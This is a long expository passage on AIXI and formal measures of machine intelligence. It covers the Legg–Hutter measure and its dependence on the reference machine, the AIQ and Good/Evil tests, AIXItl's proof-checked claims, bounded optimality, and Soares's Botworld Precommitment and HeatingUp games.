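Kim and Lee also tested small computable versions of the two agents. MC-AIXI-CTW, a 2011 approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. AIQI-CTW uses the same prediction method, called context tree weighting, but predicts its own rewards and does not plan. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, a simplified form of poker with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. Each agent ran on each task with eight random seeds.

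In all three tasks, AIQI-CTW did better for a given amount of running time. MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 200 futures before each move in the two games and 40 on the grid, after Kim and Lee reduced the number of simulations to keep the runs manageable. AIQI-CTW only had to compute its predictions, so it could act far more often. Its runs lasted 100,000 cycles, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on these tasks with orders of magnitude more computation. Their experiments compare how much the two programs learn in the same time on the same computer. This comparison does not apply to AIXI and the informed agent, which both have unlimited time to compute.

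## One score for all agents: the Legg–Hutter measure and tests built on it

An agent may outperform another in one environment and do worse in a different one, so ranking agents overall requires a rule for combining results. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed adding up an agent's value in every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones. Other researchers call this total the Legg–Hutter measure. It places AIXI, a chess computer and a human on the same numerical scale.

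### How the measure works

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that most of them describe "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for a policy π turns this phrase into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

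Here *E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. As before, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the policy's value in μ and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for μ. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

The cap on total reward replaces discounting. A fixed discount factor limits how far ahead an agent plans, and Legg and Hutter didn't want a measure of general intelligence to contain such a limit.

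The weights are necessary because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

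An environment with a long program is not necessarily difficult. A complex environment might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it does not affect the ranking.

Adding up scores from many environments also reduces the influence of luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the 13th note, a sensible player has learned to say "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who says it. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. The measure includes this environment, but it also includes simpler ones in which the pattern continues, so learning from experience raises an agent's overall score.

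Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank several agents by argument, without calculating scores. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. An agent that records, for each observation, which actions have led to reward comes higher, because even very simple environments contain regularities that it can use. It also outranks Deep Blue, which plays chess very well but can do nothing else. An agent that remembers more of its history, or looks further ahead, ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter are unsure where to place humans. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so they think people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

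### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure gives environments the same weights as the universal prior, under which AIXI maximises expected reward.

Leike and Hutter express this as an identity, $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=V^\pi_\xi$, which means that a policy's score is its value in a single environment, the mixture ξ. No agent can beat AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure because AIXI knows how the measure weights its environments, just as no agent can beat the previous section's AIμ in μ because AIμ knows μ. All agents are scored on the same mixture, but only AIXI is guaranteed to start with beliefs that match it. By Skalse's epistemic standard, an agent with a different prior has faced a different problem.

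The case for calling AIXI intelligent therefore has to rest on the arguments for the measure, not on AIXI's first place. Legg and Hutter argue that they took a mainstream definition and formalised it step by step. They also acknowledge that they derived the formula from Hutter's earlier ranking of policies, which he had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. If we accept the definition and the weights, we can learn from AIXI what the most intelligent agent would do, but if we reject the weights, we learn only that AIXI is best at a test based on its own prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

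The formula is more informative about agents other than AIXI, because it does not settle in advance which of two robots will score higher. But a high score need not come from reasoning. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes by storing AIXI's actions for the first *k* cycles in a table. If rewards lose 1% of their weight with each cycle, a table for the first 459 cycles is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with only two possible percepts per cycle, this table would need about $10^{138}$ entries, and no single program could compute such a table for every *k*. The policy still exists, and its score is close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter accept this because they hold that only an agent's behaviour matters.

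### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

Suppose that only two environments exist, a maze with a 2-bit program and a card game with a 5-bit program. One agent earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game. The other earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game. On the reference machine *U*, the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the card game has a weight of 1/32, so the scores are

$$\text{maze agent: } \tfrac14\times0.9+\tfrac1{32}\times0.1\approx0.228$$

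$$\text{card agent: } \tfrac14\times0.1+\tfrac1{32}\times0.9\approx0.053$$

On another machine, *U′*, the card game's program is 2 bits long and the maze's is 5 bits long. Each agent still earns the same rewards in both.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Maze agent | Card agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| *U′* | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.228 |

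On *U* the maze agent scores more than four times as much as the card agent, and on *U′* the positions are reversed.

If one agent had done better in both environments, no choice of weights could have ranked it lower. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so if two agents earn different amounts of reward in any environment, each beats the other somewhere. We can therefore reverse their ranking by choosing a prior that puts enough weight on the right environment.

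The translation argument from the first section gives only weak protection. If a *c*-bit program translates between two machines, switching machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to $2^c$. The example needed only a factor of 8, or three bits, and a 100-bit program would allow a factor of about $10^{30}$. A predictor that starts with a poor choice of machine recovers after a limited number of extra errors, but an agent's score cannot recover because the weights are part of the score.

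*Universal Intelligence* concedes that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. It suggests using only simple machines and expects that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show that the choice of machine can also make AIXI itself behave badly. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives a reward of 0 in every cycle from then on. They call a prior dogmatic if it gives this environment most of the weight.

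Suppose the punishing environment has a probability of 99%, the usual mixture has 1%, and values run from 0 to 1. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.05 in both. Any other action is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the usual mixture. Its expected value is therefore at most 0.01, so AIXI does nothing.

While AIXI does nothing, the punishing environment and the usual mixture assign the same probability to everything it observes, so experience leaves the 99% unchanged. AIXI repeats the calculation in the next cycle and gets the same answer. It may take another action only if the reward it expects from doing nothing falls close to zero.

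The same construction can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

For any reference machine used in the Legg–Hutter measure, some version of AIXI built with a different machine scores as close as we like to the lowest possible. We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. If AIXI's first action is "left", we can put 99% of the weight on a heaven-and-hell environment in which only "left" leads to hell. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score within any chosen margin of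 the maximum.

If an agent's life has a fixed length of *m* cycles, a single machine can even give all policies the same score. It reads *m* extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Every way of scrambling has the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same expected reward.

Leike and Hutter conclude that a high Legg–Hutter score is "highly subjective" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. They say AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

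### Choosing a reference machine

Defenders of AIXI can reply that a prior is a form of knowledge, so choosing a reference machine means choosing what the agent initially finds plausible. An agent with good evidence that any deviation would bring permanent ruin would be right not to deviate. On this view, the dogmatic AIXI reasons well from a false belief, and we should blame whoever gave it that belief.

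The belief is also easy to correct from outside, because one record of an agent that deviated and then received a reward would rule out the punishing environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect AIXI to score well on any reference machine if agents can train on sample environments before the test. However, a dogmatic AIXI would follow the same policy during training and never produce the evidence needed to correct its belief, unless someone else chose some of its actions.

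Another reply is that some machines are more natural than others. The machine that scrambles actions has no program of *m* bits or fewer, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should call such machines unnatural. They hope that their examples will help in the search for a natural machine.

A rule could exclude contrived machines by requiring a short translation program between any candidate and an ordinary machine *U*. But the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run every program for *U* with only about 7 extra bits if AIXI's fear threshold is 0.01. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, because *U* needs a description of the policy and of itself, but a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. Leike and Hutter add that such a rule only moves the problem, since someone must still choose *U*. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice in 2010 by weighting machines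 by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

People could also settle on a machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. Everyone could still write programs in their preferred language and translate them into the agreed one. The proposal concerns prediction, where the choice of machine has a limited effect. Leike and Hutter show that no comparable limit is guaranteed for AIXI. A convention would make published scores comparable, but it would not be evidence that they measure intelligence.

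### AIQ: a test made of random programs

Nobody can compute the Legg–Hutter measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness therefore built an approximation called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random bits until they form a complete program, runs an agent in the environment that the program describes, and records the reward. It then averages the rewards over many such runs. Shorter programs come up more often, so the average automatically gives simpler environments more weight, as the Legg–Hutter measure does.

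The reference machine was a version of BF, a minimal programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight commands move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read input, write output, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10% of programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle.

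They ran each program twice, once with the sign of all rewards reversed. Any agent that ignores its rewards, including one that acts at random, has an expected score of 0, because it behaves the same way in both versions and the two totals cancel. This rules out one of the absurd results above, since an agent that always does nothing scores 0 on a test with this symmetry, whatever weights the designer gives to the pairs of environments.

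Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq keeps an average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues introduced in 2010.

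MC-AIXI considers only models that predict the next percept from a limited stretch of recent history, and it plans by simulating a random sample of futures.

In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order listed, with Random last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness suggest that MC-AIXI's more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. They tried to modify it to do equally well in short episodes but failed.

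Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI had no guarantee of coming first, because its prior was not the test's own distribution and its search was limited. Its success in long episodes is therefore evidence that an agent modelled on AIXI can do well in a wide variety of small environments. In episodes of 50,000 cycles, its score rose consistently as it planned with more simulated futures. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

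The test gave every agent the same number of cycles, but MC-AIXI used so much more computation that Legg and Veness could not run it on as many programs as the others. Kim and Lee later gave a version of MC-AIXI and a model-free agent equal running time, and the model-free agent did better. The results do not conflict, because the first study held the number of cycles equal and the second held running time equal.

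Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols on the tape, the size of the observations, and the order in which programs wrote rewards and observations, but none of these changes made an important difference to the results. All the tests used some form of BF, though, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that dependence on the reference machine is perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. A ranking that stays the same under small changes to BF might still change with a reference machine based on three-dimensional space and simple physics, which they mention as an alternative.

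### Humans and Q-learning on the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave 20 people and a Q-learning program the same test. The people were PhD students, researchers and teaching staff, aged 20 to 50, from a university department.

Each environment was a small network of cells. Two computer-controlled characters, called Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The contestant saw all the cells and both characters, but did not know which was which. To score well, it had to identify Good and predict where Good would go next. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a random player had an expected average of 0.

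Each contestant played seven environments, which increased in size from 3 cells to 9. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. All seven together took 350 steps, or a little over 20 minutes at four seconds per step.

| | Humans | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

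The difference between the means could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.51). With only 20 people, this does not prove that people and the program were equally good, but the test did not show a large human advantage. Both scored lower on more complex patterns, and this relationship was stronger for the program.

The comparison was fair by Skalse's physical standard. Each person played the same seven environments as one run of the program, with the same movements and rewards. The person and the program played separately, so neither could interfere with the other.

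The people saw coloured squares and symbols on a screen, while Q-learning received a string such as 101|000|010, in which each block is a cell and each digit marks whether a particular character is there. Insa Cabrera (2011) explains in his master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, that he wrote this clearer description because the test's normal observations did not suit Q-learning.

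To prepare Q-learning, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 sessions, and used the best one. The people received only instructions, but they could carry what they had learned from one environment to the next, whereas Q-learning started afresh each time.

Another experiment in the thesis shows how much the description of the environment mattered. Insa Cabrera placed several artificial agents in the same environment. Q-learning did worse, even though the others did not take any of its rewards, because it treated every new arrangement of the other agents as a new situation and had to learn what to do in each. A simple program that followed Good did as well as before.

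Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' test placed Q-learning level with humans. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They had simplified the environments considerably, and Good and Evil never reacted to the contestant. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. But the result also fits Legg and Hutter's 2007 suggestion that humans may not score far above some learning algorithms on a truly general measure.

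Both studies judged their test by whether it ranked the agents as the researchers expected. Legg and Veness counted it in AIQ's favour that it produced the expected ranking. When the test with Good and Evil produced an unexpected one, its designers blamed the test. If we correct a test whenever its ranking surprises us, we cannot learn much from it about which agents are more intelligent. Legg and Veness recognise part of this problem, noting that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct.

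### AIXI as an upper bound

*From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 by a group that includes Legg and Hutter, places AIXI at the top of a scale of machine intelligence because no agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score. The scale starts with human-level AI, followed by superintelligence, which the paper informally describes as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

This use of AIXI doesn't require a test. Much of Leike and Hutter's criticism doesn't apply to it either, since each reference machine still has a highest score and a version of AIXI that achieves it. But no single version achieves the highest score on every machine, and a version built for one machine can score near the bottom on another, as the dogmatic prior shows.

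The upper bound also doesn't tell us how far today's systems are from it. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give no reward and others give the maximum reward whatever an agent does. Nobody can calculate AIXI's exact score. *From AGI to ASI* bases its discussion of the pace of progress on benchmark results and the growth of effective computing power, which it estimates at about tenfold a year.

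The Legg–Hutter measure does not account for computing power. Two agents that choose the same actions receive the same score, even if one needs a second for each choice and the other needs a century. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. They argue that we would not call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as an important but separate quality.

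*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) accounts for resources by scoring an algorithm together with the hardware it runs on. Because the original measure is uncomputable in practice, the paper also replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. This makes the score easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, and a different choice can reverse a ranking, just as a different reference machine can.

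## Equal limits on size and time: AIXItl and the Precommitment game

A contest under equal resources gives every agent the same limits on program size and computing steps per action. AIXI cannot enter because no program of any size can compute its actions. Hutter therefore designed a computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, and proved that, in a special sense, no program below a chosen size and running time can outdo it. In 2014 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, described a game that a very small program wins and AIXI*tl* loses however long it trains.

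The game does not contradict the theorem, because in Hutter's setting only an agent's actions can affect its reward, while in Soares's game the contents of its memory can too.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses and eventually settle on the right answer, even if no one can tell when it has done so. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) requires any ideal agent to be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate the answers to harder problems.

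*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could use it to build an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. When AIXI acts in this environment, its predictions along its own history become accurate, so the reward it expects falls towards 0. But the environment is computable, so it has some fixed weight *w* in AIXI's prior, and the expected reward for doing something else is always at least *w*. Once AIXI's expected reward falls below *w*, AIXI would have to act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

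Two actions with exactly the same value create a further difficulty for limit computability. Suppose the left lever is worth 5 and successive estimates for the right lever are 5.1, 4.99, 5.001, 4.9999 and so on. A procedure that always picks the higher estimate will switch levers forever. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The procedure can then keep its current choice unless another lever looks clearly better, so it eventually stops switching.

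They also had to change how AIXI counts reward over an infinite life. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts, so the environment ends. Hutter's older definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. An agent using that definition would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity of zeros over a reward of 1 after which the environment ends. The newer definition counts every reward the agent receives. With it, a version of AIXI that tolerates a margin of ε is limit computable.

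Both papers' abstracts state that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but the results they list for AIXI establish this only for the older definition with an infinite life, on some reference machines. For the newer definition, they show that exact AIXI is not computable, and that a procedure could settle on its actions with access to a device that solves the halting problem. The listed results do not rule out a procedure that settles on AIXI's actions without such a device.

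Allowing a small margin of error does not make AIXI computable either. *On the Computability of AIXI* constructs a reference machine that gives a lot of weight to an environment in which the agent sees a signal encoding a number *n* and then chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. The risky action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the *n*th program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The better action's value is always higher by at least 1/8, so an agent that stays within 1/9 of the best value must choose correctly every time. Computing its choices would therefore solve the halting problem.

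A limit-computable version of AIXI would be of little use in a timed contest. We could stop it after a million steps and use its current guess, but there is no general way to tell how much reward we would lose by acting on that guess.

### Searching for policies instead of environments

An obvious substitute for AIXI keeps the same equation but drops every environment whose program is longer than *l* bits or needs more than *t* steps. Hutter finds this agent practically useless. It still has to search every possible future. With two actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 20 cycles, there are $2^{40}$ futures, about a trillion, and the agent must weigh each under up to $2^l$ environments.

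The guarantee for this agent is also weak. The agent does at least as well as planners that know a suitable environment and search the same tree of futures by brute force. In chess, a brute-force planner with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly, so an agent could outplay it and still be bad at chess.

AIXI*tl* instead searches through programs for the agent itself. Such a program can use shortcuts rather than examine every future, and it can store results from earlier cycles so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Hutter doubts that any AI system of practical interest works without reusing earlier results.

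### How AIXItl chooses an action

In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and a numerical claim, which estimates the future reward the program would earn under the universal prior if it controlled the agent from then on. AIXI*tl* takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

A program that did nothing and claimed a billion would win every time, so AIXI*tl* admits only programs that come with a proof of honesty. The proof must show that in every cycle *k*, after every possible history, the claim is no higher than the program's real value:

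$$w^p_k\;\le\;V^{p\xi}_{k}$$

Here $w^p_k$ is the claim of program *p*, and $V^{p\xi}_k$ is the future reward that *p* would earn on average under the universal prior ξ. Hutter calls *p* a valid approximation if its claim never exceeds this average reward.

AIXI*tl* has three settings: the maximum program length *l*, the maximum number of steps per cycle *t*, and the maximum proof length $l_P$.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
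2. Discard every program longer than *l* bits.
3. Give each remaining program *t* steps per cycle. If it hasn't finished by then, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything.
4. Run all the programs on the actual history.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and return to step 4.

Nobody can compute the real value $V^{p\xi}_k$, but a program can still claim a value that provably doesn't exceed it. For example, it can run candidate environments for a million steps and count only the reward it has already found. This figure is a lower bound because more computing can only raise it. Given enough time and long enough proofs, such claims can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value, which is the highest any policy could have.

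AIXI*tl* requires an enormous amount of computation. If *l* is 20 bits and *t* is 1,000 steps, it runs about a million programs for 1,000 steps each, or about a billion steps per action. Before its first action, it must also check $2^{l_P}$ possible proofs, each of which takes about $l_P^2$ steps. For proofs of 100 bits, roughly the space needed to store a 12-letter word as ordinary text, this is about $10^{34}$ steps. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would need around 400 million years. Useful proofs would be much longer, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible proofs to check.

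Hutter uses encryption to show how AIXI and AIXI*tl* differ in this respect. The rule for decrypting an RSA message from its public key has a short description, so AIXI needs very little information to learn it. The time it takes to factor the key doesn't count in the theory. AIXI*tl* would have to find the factors during its setup, and Hutter says no practical setup time would be long enough.

### Which rivals the theorem covers

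Hutter's theorem covers every program that meets three conditions:

- it is at most *l* bits long;
- it takes at most *t* steps per cycle;
- a proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that it never overstates its value.

For any such program, the theorem guarantees that AIXI*tl*'s claim is at least as high after every history. Hutter calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent". The guarantee concerns claims, and a higher claim does not always bring more reward. Suppose there are three candidates:

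| Program | Action | Claim | Real value | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 3 | 8 | Yes, with proof |
| B | Right | 5 | 5 | Yes, with proof |
| C | Left | 1,000 | 0 | No |

AIXI*tl* discards C during setup because C has no proof of honesty. It then follows B because B's claim is higher than A's, although A would earn more. A meets all three conditions of the theorem, and the theorem holds because AIXI*tl*'s claim of 5 is higher than A's claim of 3.

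Hutter acknowledges that AIXI*tl* is superior only to programs that can justify their actions. A strong chess program might choose excellent moves without being able to prove anything about its expected reward under the universal prior. It could always claim 0, which is easy to prove honest if rewards are never negative, but then the theorem guarantees only that AIXI*tl* claims at least 0. The theorem also doesn't cover programs whose claims are honest but have no proof of honesty, or only a proof longer than $l_P$ bits.

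AIXI*tl* can also lose reward by changing programs partway through a plan. Suppose program P begins a plan that will earn a reward of 10 in the next cycle, and correctly claims 10. In the next cycle, P runs out of time while calculating its new claim, which therefore counts as 0. Program Q claims 2, so AIXI*tl* follows Q and earns 2 instead of the 10 it would have earned by staying with P. To avoid this loss, a program must be able to continue what another has started. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game, which is usually difficult, whereas replacing a player between games is easy.

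AIXI*tl* also uses more computing time than its rivals. Hutter describes it as more intelligent than any other agent with limits *t* and *l*, but it needs about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per action. In the example above, its rivals get 1,000 steps and it uses about a billion. AIXI*tl* easily meets the limit on length, because its own program grows only with the logarithm of its three settings. Hutter suggests that there may be no universal agent that keeps to the same time limit as its rivals.

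### Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard in 1995 that does hold the machine equal. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program would earn more on the same machine in the same environments:

$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,L_M}V(p,M,E)$$

Here *M* is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is the set of environments. The value *V* measures what the machine achieves while running the program, so slow computation can lower it. If the environment moves to its next step after a minute, a program that needs an hour to find the perfect action gains no value from finding it.

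A bounded optimal program doesn't have to prove anything about itself. Program A in the table above is better than program B by this standard because it earns more. But the definition doesn't include a method for finding the best program. AIXI*tl* searches for good programs while it runs, without knowing its environment in advance, whereas bounded optimality requires a designer to do the search beforehand and specify which environments count.

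Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, under which a program may run on a faster machine, as long as the speedup factor stays the same however complex the problems become. This would not help AIXI*tl* much, since its extra computing time doubles with each additional bit of program length.

### The Precommitment game

Soares set his game in Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots move and carry cargo. Each robot contains a simple computer that stores its data and program in numbered registers, which other robots can inspect.

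The game uses two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. The player writes Rob's program and scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end of the fifth step. Omega has shields, so Rob cannot take its cargo by force.

Omega will exchange its \$100 cargo for Rob's \$1 cargo, but only if Rob's registers show that Rob has already committed itself to the trade. To get the \$100, Rob must do the following:

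1. Move to the right cell.
2. Arrange its first eight registers in the pattern that Omega checks for.
3. Drop its own cargo, while Omega drops the \$100.
4. Pick up the \$100.
5. Move back to the left cell.

Omega only compares the first eight registers with a fixed pattern. It doesn't try to simulate Rob, since Rob's computer may be large enough to run AIXI*tl*. This test never accepts a robot that would break the bargain, but it does reject some that would have kept it.

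| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| R0, R1, R2 | The current program, the input and the output |
| R3 | An empty value |
| R4 | The command to drop the cargo |
| R5 | A wait loop, followed by the program in R6 |
| R6 | A program that copies R4 into the output and then runs R7 |
| R7 | A wait loop, followed by any program |

A wait loop makes the robot pause until the next step. The loop ends only when the output register is empty, and Botworld empties that register at the start of each step. A robot with this pattern in its registers will therefore drop its cargo on the next step and do nothing else until that step is over. Afterwards, R7 can start a program from any other register, including one that picks up the \$100 and goes home.

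Soares wrote a small robot that follows these five steps and wins. If Rob runs AIXI*tl* instead, AIXI*tl* receives its percepts through the input register and puts its actions in the output register. It has no command that changes the other registers, so they never match Omega's pattern. It can end with at most the \$1 it started with.

Training doesn't help AIXI*tl* win. In Soares's version for learning agents, the game repeats indefinitely and Rob's registers carry over from one round to the next. AIXI*tl* could learn exactly what Omega checks and predict the result of every available command, but no command would produce the pattern Omega checks for. Omega would keep the \$100 even if AIXI*tl* sent the same commands as the winning robot.

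This last point explains why the game does not refute Hutter's theorem. In his setting, a percept can depend only on earlier actions and percepts, so two agents with the same history of actions and percepts face the same future. In the Precommitment game, two robots can send the same commands and get different results because their registers differ, so no environment of Hutter's kind describes the game for both. Soares adds that the Legg–Hutter measure cannot directly score a robot like Rob, because the measure also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment.

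The result of applying Skalse's physical standard depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent. If Rob's registers belong to the agent, the small robot and AIXI*tl* start with the same grid, the same cargo and the same Omega. If the registers belong to the environment, the two robots start in different environments, and they also have different actions because only the small robot can rewrite its registers.

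Anyone can design an environment that punishes a particular agent. Since AIXI*tl* is computable, someone could build the hostile environment from the proof above, which would give AIXI*tl* no reward and reward any agent that behaved differently. Soares argues that his game doesn't single out AIXI*tl* in this way, because Omega trades with any robot whose registers match the pattern, without checking whether it is running AIXI*tl*.

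### The HeatingUp game

An agent's hardware can affect its reward even when nobody reads its program. In Soares's HeatingUp game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but Rob needs a long calculation to work out how to exploit Omega. Omega can cooperate or defect. The table gives Rob's payoff first and Omega's second.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
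| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A long calculation warms Rob's processor, and Omega can measure the temperature. Omega defects if Rob heats up and cooperates otherwise. A robot that stays cool and cooperates gets 2. AIXI*tl* has to run its whole collection of programs to choose each action, so it cannot choose to skip the calculation. It therefore heats up and gets 1, even if it finally chooses to cooperate.

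The Omega that Soares describes defects whenever Rob heats up, so it wouldn't help Rob to run hot in every round while still cooperating. A flexible Omega might learn to ignore Rob's temperature in that case, because the temperature would be unrelated to Rob's intentions.

### Does the wiring decide the result?

A defender of AIXI*tl* can blame the connection between the program and the robot. AIXI*tl* outputs a string of bits, and the designer has to decide what those bits do to Rob. If the designer left out the command for moving right, no program could reach Omega, however intelligent. In the Precommitment game, the designer has left out the command for changing registers.

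Soares agrees that if AIXI*tl* were outside Botworld and wrote Rob's program before the game, it could write one that wins. The same algorithm could therefore earn \$100 as Rob's designer but only \$1 as Rob's program. But he argues that performance inside the world is what matters, because any agent we build will be inside it.

The simplest repair is to let AIXI*tl* write to Rob's program registers. Soares replies that the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*. After the first action, Rob would run whatever program AIXI*tl* had written, and Hutter's proofs would not apply to that program. It might not learn from experience or even have a model of its environment. An early experiment could easily replace AIXI*tl* with a program that does nothing.

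A more careful design keeps a backup of AIXI*tl*. AIXI*tl* receives the contents of the registers as its observation, and its action is a complete new program for Rob. The machine saves a copy of AIXI*tl* before the new program starts. When the program ends, the machine restores AIXI*tl*, which observes the result and chooses again. To protect the backup, the designer can use a programming language in which every program finishes and none can reach the saved copy.

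This design could in principle pass Omega's test. Omega checks only the first eight registers, so the backup can be stored in a later one, and R7 can start the program that restores it. The designer would have to make an exception for the wait loops, which end only because Botworld moves on to the next step. AIXI*tl* could then output the whole pattern as a single action, be restored after the trade, pick up the \$100 and go home.

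The design also makes the game fit Hutter's setting again. The contents of the registers are now part of AIXI*tl*'s action, so Omega responds the same way whenever AIXI*tl* takes the same action after the same history. In the HeatingUp game, AIXI*tl* could hand control to a simple program that cooperates for many rounds, but Omega might still detect the heat from choosing that program.

The backup reply therefore refutes the claim that no machine running AIXI*tl* can rewrite its own registers. Soares's result still holds for the direct connection, in which AIXI*tl* controls only the output register. He had already acknowledged that some variant might learn to win, but he considered this a backward way to study self-modification and preferred models designed for it.

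AIXI*tl* still does not control the backup. The design would fail if Omega required all the other registers to be empty, or if an accident damaged the saved copy. AIXI*tl* could not represent the loss of its backup as the end of its own decisions.

### Did the winner simply know the game?

Soares wrote the winning robot with full knowledge of Omega's rules, while AIXI*tl* has to learn them, so the small robot's \$100 is poor evidence that it is the better agent in general. The robot resembles the informed agent AIμ, which beats AIXI because it starts with the right information. Soares acknowledges that his robot is "hardly a rational agent", since it only follows a fixed list of instructions.

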